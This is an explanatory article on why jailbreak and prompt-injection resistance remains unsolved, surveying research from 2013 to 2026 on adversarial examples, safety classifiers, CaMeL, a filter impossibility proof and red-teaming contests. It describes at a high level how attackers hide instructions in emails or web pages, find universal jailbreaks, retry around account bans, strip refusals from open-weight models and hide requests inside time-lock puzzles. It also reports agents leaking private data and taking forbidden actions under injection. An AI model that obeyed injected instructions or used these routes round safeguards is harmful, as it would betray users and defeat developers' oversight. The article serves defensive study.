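# The claim that adversarial robustness and jailbreak resistance remain unsolved

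## The January 2025 finding and the problem it describes

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model behaves on the worst inputs an attacker can choose. In chatbots and other general-purpose AI, the practical problem is jailbreaking. Developers train these systems to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the user that help anyway. Researchers have studied the underlying weakness since at least 2004, early on in spam filters and from 2013 in programs that label photographs.

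The best-known official statement of the problem is in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and 96 experts contributed. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. Britain commissioned the report as host of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, according to the government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and Bengio's group presented it at the Paris summit in February 2025. The report is meant for policymakers but recommends no policy, so its findings on safeguards are an interpretation of the evidence available up to 5 December 2024. A second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February 2026.

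On training, the experts concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". They singled out adversarial training, in which developers collect inputs that make a model fail and then train the model to handle them, noting that attackers could still find ways round it "with low to moderate effort". They rated monitoring only slightly better. It includes filters and safety classifiers (separate models that read inputs or outputs and block those classified as harmful), but "moderately skilled users can often circumvent these safeguards". They also judged it "generally easy" to devise new jailbreaks that worked on the most advanced models of the day.

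"No known method gives robust protection" is a fair paraphrase, though it loses some of the original's qualifications. The original uses "no current method" in its passage on training, but "often" on monitoring. "Reliably" also sets a high bar, since a safeguard that stops 99 attempts in 100 would not meet it. The experts did credit layered defences with improving safety, and thought that further research might come to favour defenders where a company keeps its model's internals private. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had focused on the lack of proof, writing that "no existing techniques currently provide quantitative guarantees" of safety. By January 2025 the concern was that people were getting past the safeguards.

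Bengio's group found that people can break safeguards with low to moderate effort. The group could not tell how widely people outside research used jailbreaks to do damage, so calling the problem "unsolved" does not establish that it is dangerous.

A safeguard is any measure, trained into the model or placed around it, that a developer uses to try to stop an AI system from giving harmful help. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's testing work with leading AI companies, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as something like a recipe that consistently yields accurate harmful information over the many exchanges a serious project would take. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour. In prompt injection, an attacker, who need not be the user, hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them, perhaps by disclosing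 private information.

In red-teaming, authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. If they find none, that is weak evidence that the system is safe. The January 2025 experts pointed out that developers' early testing had missed jailbreaks that users later found.

### From image classifiers to chatbots

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a leading image classifier labelled correctly and altered each by an amount a person could hardly see. In one set, which included no ostriches, the classifier then labelled every picture "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples. A classifier of handwritten digits was still right 51% of the time when random noise made the images barely readable, but a deliberately chosen change about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.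 Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one model.

Defences followed quickly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used adversarial training to cut a digit classifier's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The retrained model's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained against a much stronger attack and kept 89% accuracy on digits and 46% on small colour photographs. They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

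Research over the next few years weakened that hope. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on an effect that attackers could get round. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote that other researchers quickly showed that most papers proposing defences were wrong. They blamed poor testing and urged everyone to use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

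People took the advice, but it helped less than one might expect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and each attack had to be tuned by hand. So carelessness was only part of the problem, because even a competent inventor who tries in good faith to break a defence can miss an attack that someone else later finds.

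Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that even the problem of small adversarial changes to images "remain[s] largely unsolved". Papers on it were still appearing in February 2026, including *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Chatbots had the old weakness too. The earliest accounts of prompt injection that Rando and colleagues cite are from 2022, and over the next two years researchers published many jailbreaks, some written by hand and some generated by other models. Developers patched the ones they learned of. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report*, leading systems resisted most of the older methods it listed, all of which had worked on systems of their day, but new ones kept appearing.

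Early studies decided whether an attack had worked by searching the reply for stock phrases. Later ones used another language model to judge, and many of these counted any reply short of a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. High success rates from those years are therefore good evidence that refusals were brittle, but much weaker evidence that anyone obtained something dangerous.

### Average error and robust error

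The gap between a good test score and good behaviour under attack has an exact form. Write x for an input, y for the correct response, f(x) for the model's response, and L for the loss, which we can take to be 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. Ordinary testing estimates the average error,

E[L(f(x), y)]

where E stands for the average over inputs the model normally meets. Now let A(x) be the set of changes open to the attacker, that is, every altered version x′ that the attacker could submit in place of x. The robust error is

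E[max over x′ in A(x) of L(f(x′), y)]

The "max" in the formula selects the worst version of each input in the set, so one bad version among a billion good ones counts as a complete failure.

The two numbers can differ greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in the most damaging direction, the error rate rose to 99%.

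Robust error is also harder to measure than average error. To estimate average error, a tester draws a few hundred or a few thousand inputs and counts the mistakes. As Carlini and colleagues explain, nobody can search all of A(x), so testers have to approximate robust error by attacking the model. The error an attack finds is only a lower bound on robust error, and a failed attack proves very little because a better one may exist.

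A toy model shows how tiny changes can add up to a wrong answer. Suppose a model takes 1,000 inputs, multiplies each by a weight of either +1 or −1, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. A picture of a cat scores 5. The attacker lowers every input with a weight of +1 by 0.01 and raises every input with a weight of −1 by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by 0.01, so together they lower it by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The score falls from 5 to −5, and the model no longer answers "cat", though no input moved by more than 0.01. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the total would typically have shifted by about 0.3 (0.01 times the square root of 1,000).

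Goodfellow and colleagues' general rule is that the shift equals the size of the change, times the average size of a weight, times the number of inputs. They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this argument, because the networks it measured were less linear along the attack direction than in random directions. The toy model still shows that an ordinary model can be vulnerable, but it should not be taken as the explanation of why a chatbot fails.

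### Why text is harder still

Image researchers at least agreed on what A(x) was. It typically contained every image in which no pixel differed from the original by more than a small amount, such as 8/255 of the brightness range. A limit like this makes sense because turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog doesn't count as an attack on a classifier.

Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks have no natural limit. A harmful answer is a failure whatever the user typed, so A(x) includes every message anyone could write, at any length and over any number of turns. Attackers can also change an open-weight model itself, because anyone can download and alter its parameters. The loss L is also hard to specify, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Even people, unless they are experts, struggle to judge whether dangerous instructions would work.

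Software can calculate how to change each pixel of an image to fool a classifier, and so come close to the worst-case attack. Defenders of language models lack this tool, which would be their best one. Text is made of separate words that cannot be changed by tiny amounts, automated search does little better than chance, and human experts still find the strongest attacks. The need for skilled labour makes these attacks more expensive, which is some comfort, but it also means that developers cannot compute the worst case and have to train against whatever attacks people have found.

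Rando and colleagues argue that even a narrow goal for a chatbot, such as never explaining how to build a bomb, is hard to define and harder to check, because the same knowledge can take so many forms. They are answering the more hopeful view that preventing jailbreaks is easier than making an image classifier get every picture right. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack than older ones, but see this as progress on average inputs, with barely any on the worst ones. I would give this a little less weight as a second opinion than its tone suggests, because one of the four authors, Florian Tramèr, also belonged to the writing group of the January 2025 report.

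Once a developer releases a system, attackers can study its safeguards at leisure. Carlini and colleagues borrow a rule from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The developer can respond to a new kind of attack, but someone has to notice an example of it first. In one study that Bengio's group cite, a system defended successfully against more than 95% of attacks after seeing a single example of the same kind.

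### The arithmetic of trying again

The attacker may also retry. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Over 1,000 attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would have to lower the success rate per attempt to roughly one in 100,000.

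The formula is just as discouraging for testers. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who runs a million random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail.

The 63% assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not, so it should not be read as a forecast. Suppose an attempt succeeds 10% of the time on one request in a hundred and never succeeds on the other ninety-nine. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts at a randomly chosen request succeeds is only about 1%. The 63% can also be too low, because p rises when an attacker learns from each refusal.

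Providers can also limit n by banning accounts. If a ban arrives after 20 attempts, the formula gives the attacker about a 2% chance per account, and the thousand attempts require fifty accounts. The protection this gives depends on how quickly the provider notices and how easily the attacker can open another account. An attacker running an open-weight model on their own computer has no account to ban, so only patience and computing time limit n.

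## Defences built in 2025 and early 2026

Because attackers can keep retrying, a developer has to make its defences fail rarely and make each attack take a lot of effort. The best evidence that this is possible comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its researchers published a defence in January 2025, the same month as the *International AI Safety Report*, and, a year later, a successor that needs much less compute. Both rely on safety classifiers.

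### Classifiers trained from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The allowed list is meant to stop the classifiers from blocking everything that sounds like chemistry.

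The team then had a language model without safety training write requests and answers in every category, harmful and harmless. They varied these examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the result. The input classifier reads the user's message, and the output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful and stops it if the estimate passes a set level. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

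Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for a prototype defence. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained qualifying answers to all ten questions.

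The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless topics. It blocked over 95% of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks, whereas the model's safety training alone blocked 14%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. These increases were tolerable, but the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so the paper doesn't establish that a single system was both robust to those attacks and practical to use.

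In February 2025 Anthropic opened a model guarded by classifiers to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, 339 people got past at least the first question, and together they spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The company argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told entrants at once whether an answer was good enough and the classifiers were not updated during the week. The point about the grader is sound, because someone trying to make a weapon without expertise would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked.

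The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the target, since an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues justify the target by arguing that building a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs help with nearly all of them. Their best red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six questions in ten. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a full answer for each step of a ten-step project, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and Sharma and colleagues call their own, similar model illustrative. Under the same assumptions, an attacker who already knew nine of the steps would have a 60% chance of getting the last one.

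### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that the output classifier missed some harmful answers because it checked them without the questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer together with the question. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. They then added a smaller classifier in front of it that passed on only suspicious exchanges. A flag from the smaller classifier triggers a second check rather than a refusal, so it can be oversensitive without disrupting users.

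In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the internal numbers ("activations") that the guarded model computes anyway as it writes. This costs almost nothing. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the system silently on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of it. For those exchanges the system combines two scores:

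final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Red-teamers attacked each version in turn. In the table, a serious break is any attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious breaks | Attempts | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
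|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is very large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the last row is based on a single break. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce three or four breaks, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The fall in refusals is also smaller than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the rate for their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design was only 0.073%.

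Still, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that got all eight answers at even half the detail. Four attacks on the 2025 design had managed that, after 27 hours on average. According to a footnote to the two-stage results, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools, so bounty hunters' failures are a poor guide to what specialists can do.

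Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using a set of difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### The threshold and the safety margin

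A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks). One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on a collection of longer real conversations. Averages like this hide differences between users. The rise in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions, and most people never ask about reagents.

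Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same choice for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026 whose underlying hacking skill exceeds that of nearly all human experts. Anthropic set its classifiers to block harmful requests, ambiguous requests and some that are probably harmless. It calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

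In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four categories. The classifiers aim to block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and all "high-risk dual use", which includes the penetration testing that security professionals do every day. They also block a large fraction of "low-risk dual use", such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. They are meant to allow benign work such as debugging, but the margin causes some false positives there.

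The margin also limits the harm from small failures, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic, judging its own product, said that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 reached only such requests or, at worst, ambiguous ones. The drawback was strict filtering, which was obvious to outsiders. Understanding AI, in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026), judged the filters "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model".

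Fable 5's safeguards had the widest margin in biology. At launch, they blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed this margin in August. Staff rewrote the rules to exempt harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Handovers to the weaker model then fell by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still handed over, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional drug development.

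Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic presents the August change as mainly a better classifier. The 85% figure is evidence of fewer errors on harmless requests, but for harmful and dual-use requests the company reported only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger".

### Layers that fail together

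Fable 5 also has safety training, access controls and after-the-fact monitoring for patterns of misuse. Anthropic calls this combination defence in depth, meaning that the failure of one safeguard should not be enough to cause harm.

How much the extra layers add depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If the same inputs defeat all three, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers have added nothing. In general it is

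P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

If B and C each miss half of the attacks that reach them, 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of attacks get through, which is 25 times the 0.1% for independent layers. An attacker who knows the layers will look for inputs that beat all of them, so a developer should not count on the 0.1%.

Sharma and colleagues tested the layers on a sample of prompts from their bounty programme. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it, so safety training, which every major chatbot has, did very little here. Adding an input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of the prompts that got past the other layers, so the layers' failures overlapped only partly.

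Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did, although all had learned from the same kind of data. Pairing the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, and used less compute. Adding a different kind of defence is therefore more useful than adding another of the same kind. Monitoring differs most from the other layers, because it comes too late to stop the first harmful answer but can get an account banned before the user makes many more attempts.

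### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Classifiers estimate whether text is harmful, and they can be wrong. Another defence against prompt injection is to let the model read hidden instructions without giving it the power to act on them. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. A privileged model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of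 data came from and checks it against security policies before every action. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted material cannot add a step to the program. If the notes contain an instruction to email a stranger, no email goes out because the program has no step for sending it. The notes can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs, and can make the summary false. Preventing leaks through permitted steps depends on good policies. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it does not defend against jailbreaks.

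The design suits tasks that a model can plan before it has read anything. The planner has to write code to handle a tool's results before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of their format. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks at comparable task performance in *AgentDojo* (2024), a standard test with 97 everyday office and travel tasks and 629 security cases. But when Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to teams of agents doing harder, multi-step professional tasks, the success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

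Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security on a version of AgentDojo rebuilt for teams of agents. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and nearly all of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. They warn that these results don't show the newer models are immune, because stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model that testers have tried them on. CaMeL is appealing because its guarantee should hold against a cleverer attacker, while a good score on a fixed test may not.

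The guarantee covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that it generally fails when agents delegate to each other, because one agent's untrusted data can reach the next as a trusted instruction. Their fix, which keeps untrusted data separate from trusted instructions across agents, stopped the remaining attacks but lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average. The design's programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a 2025 paper on using the design in companies, argues that the language's flexibility makes strong guarantees about information flow hard to establish. It recommends a purpose-built language instead.

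### A proof that some filters must fail

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filtering has a limit that engineering cannot remove. Their main theorem concerns filters that read prompts before a more powerful model does. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

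The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that seals a message quickly but can be opened only by a long computation of fixed length. The attacker seals a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like random noise, then uses it in place of the random choices that go into composing an ordinary prompt. The resulting prompt therefore looks just like a harmless one. The model can run long enough to recover the puzzle, open it and follow the request, but the filter cannot.

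The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Finally, the filter must use substantially less compute than the model it guards, according to lecture notes from MIT (2026). Commercial filters usually meet this last condition, since a filter as large as the model would roughly double the cost of every answer.

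The theorem also requires only that one vulnerable model exist, and the one in the proof is built to open puzzles and obey the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues conceded in 2025 that this behaviour may be "contrived", but replied that artificial-looking flaws have caused real damage before, as when a thief stole more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The version published at a conference, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that an outside body's filter should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough.

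That is a good answer to a regulator who hopes to certify models from the outside, but a weaker one to a company guarding its own model. The theorem assumes that a filter cannot read the model's activations, and Anthropic's probe does. A second theorem covers filters that read answers, even filters slower than the model, but it assumes harm that neither the filter nor the model can assess at the time. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They accept that a filter for answers is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Weapons instructions fall somewhere in between, since an expert can usually recognise them.

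A worst-case proof also doesn't estimate how long an attacker would need to break a particular system. Anthropic agrees that full robustness is "probably impossible" for any model. It says its classifiers are meant to make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", and testing is needed to determine whether they do.

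## How the defences held up in tests, late 2025 to December 2026

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers allowed themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, however much work it took. Other testers also measured how much work an attack took, and some defences did better by that measure.

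### "Half of the time" in ten attempts

In November 2025 Bengio's group published the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. According to its summary, sophisticated attackers can get past safeguards "around half of the time when given 10 attempts". This figure is for prompt injection, so it doesn't mean that half of the people who ask a chatbot for help with a weapon will get it within ten tries. It comes from a graph of results that developers reported for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Bengio's group took the data from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests). The data originally came from a public contest in attacking AI agents.

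*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming competitions, held in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 leading models and did 44 simulated jobs, including one that required keeping patients' medical records private. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and every model repeatedly committed every kind of violation tested.

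Zou and colleagues call all these attacks prompt injections, but some were messages that the user typed straight into the chat, which are closer to jailbreaks. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for typed attacks. When the aim was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The contest is therefore strong evidence that the agents of early 2025 were unsafe around untrusted web pages and emails. It is much weaker evidence about whether users could get dangerous knowledge from them, because only one of its four categories concerned prohibited content, and that category included scams and copyrighted text.

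The Key Update's figure of "half" after "10 attempts" also depends heavily on which models and attacks a tester picks. Zou and colleagues replayed 4,700 of the contest's successful attacks against 19 models and found a higher rate. After one attack per task, the models had broken their rules on 20% to 60% of the tasks. After ten, most models had broken them on nearly all. The replayed attacks had all worked on some model before, so an attacker starting from nothing would probably do worse at first. But attackers can reuse attacks that worked on other models, since those that beat the most robust models usually beat the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

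The *International AI Safety Report 2026* printed nearly the same graph in February 2026, so its finding that the success rate "has been falling, but remains relatively high" is not a second measurement. On jailbreaks, its experts wrote that developers "still cannot fully prevent" even well-known and overtly harmful behaviour, such as giving instructions for crimes. That wording is slightly milder than the January 2025 version, since a safeguard can be reliable without being perfect. The experts also thought that attacks had become more difficult, but that progress on the worst case had been slow.

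According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran further rounds of its prompt-injection contest in late 2025, in early 2026, and in April, June, July and August 2026. The scenarios were ones in which a successful attack would leak private data, destroy files or move money. New rounds are useful because developers can train against old attacks, which makes a good score on those attacks less meaningful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the lowest attack success rate so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. The score is for Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the extra classifiers for biology and hacking. Those classifiers are not designed to stop prompt injection, so the score should be a fair guide to Fable 5 too.

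### How long experts need

The best evidence on jailbreaks comes from testers at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that they found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. Davies, who works on these tests, said the same in December 2025. By then it was clear that no leading company had solved the problem in the strict sense. The results on how long the attacks took to find are more interesting.

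| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of request | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different companies, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

People usually cite the first row as progress. The testers broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, but for the later one they had to invent a new attack, which took about 40 times as long. However, this is a single pair of models, and the Institute doesn't name them. In the third row, models of about the same age from different companies differ by a factor of ten. If the two models in the first row also came from different companies, some of the 40-fold increase reflects that difference rather than the six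 months between them.

The second row shows that results for biology may not hold for other kinds of misuse. Companies have concentrated their strongest safeguards on biological misuse, partly because strict filters there block fewer harmless requests than they would in, say, hacking. A classifier built to detect one kind of harm does little to stop others. The Institute found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. This helps to explain why a developer can publish impressive test results while people online post screenshots of the same model saying something awful.

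Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and it is hard to convert into the time a real attacker would need. The testers are experts, and the Institute expects a novice to take far longer. The testers have also had help that outsiders do not get. OpenAI says that for tests of its biological safeguards it gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also turned off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others separately. Attacking a system with some safeguards off helps to find weak parts but doesn't show that the complete system would have failed. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need more than seven hours, though how much more is unknown, and seven hours is still not long for a well-funded group.

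The Institute also says that its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Specialists can apparently avoid most of the loss of accuracy that Cunningham and colleagues measured, so developers may not be able to rely on that loss to protect the public after a break. For the two models in the first row, however, the Institute measured only how often the model complied, not whether a novice could have used the answers.

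### Whether more capable models resist attack by themselves

Davies found that more capable models in the Gray Swan contest were, on average, a little more robust to attack. He was testing some researchers' hope that the problem would fade as models became more intelligent, because a model that understood what an attacker was trying to do would decline to help. He plotted each model's resistance to attack against its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and fitted a straight line. The fit had an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness.

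Capability and robustness were only loosely related in individual models. Zou and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of comparable ability, differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did much better on capability tests, but its robustness did not improve to match. Giving models more time to reason made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly helped o3-mini.

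An R² of 0.097 is weaker evidence than it sounds, though. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and with only about 20 models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.2 to 0.7. The data are therefore compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one. They also come from models of early 2025, so they are of little use for predicting whether much more capable models would behave differently.

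The second row of the table is better evidence against the hope. The same model took 5 hours to break on biological misuse and 10 minutes on other harms. The model's intelligence can't explain this 30-fold difference, which Davies attributes to companies investing in protecting one subject and neglecting the rest. The Institute adds that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if the monitor guarding it is weaker and can't interpret everything the model can. Ball and colleagues' impossibility proof relies on the same kind of gap between monitor and model.

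### Open-weight models

All of these times apply to systems that the developer controls, whereas attackers control their own copies of an open-weight model. The Institute reports that basic techniques that need few resources can remove the refusals that developers train into such models, and that users can disable any separate classifier. The developer cannot patch a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The Institute's testers took about as long to break them as to break the worst-defended closed systems.

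Researchers have tried to make the safeguards harder to remove. One approach, unlearning, trains a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge. The Second Key Update cites research in which people reversed the unlearning by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data has worked better. This seems effective for broad, complicated subjects such as weapons development, but less so for simple behaviour such as producing offensive text. Finding every harmful document in a large training dataset is also difficult.

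OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Its staff deliberately retrained the models for harmful purposes and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that the retrained models still fell short of the company's threshold for high capability. That is reassuring about the harm those models could do, but only because their capabilities were limited even after retraining, so the reassurance will not carry over to more capable open-weight models.

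This limits what safeguards on closed models can achieve. In late 2025 the Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the benchmark. If that gap holds, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by less than a year, unless developers of open models also found a way to withhold it. The Institute still thinks the delay is worthwhile, because governments and companies can use it to prepare. A few months might be enough to fix vulnerable software, for example, but probably not to build new defences against a pandemic.

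### The tests of 2026

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Until then, one of the defenders' main reassurances had been that such attacks needed skilled human labour. Somebody still has to build the tool and pay for the attempts, but hours of expert time are now a less reliable measure of how hard a system is to break.

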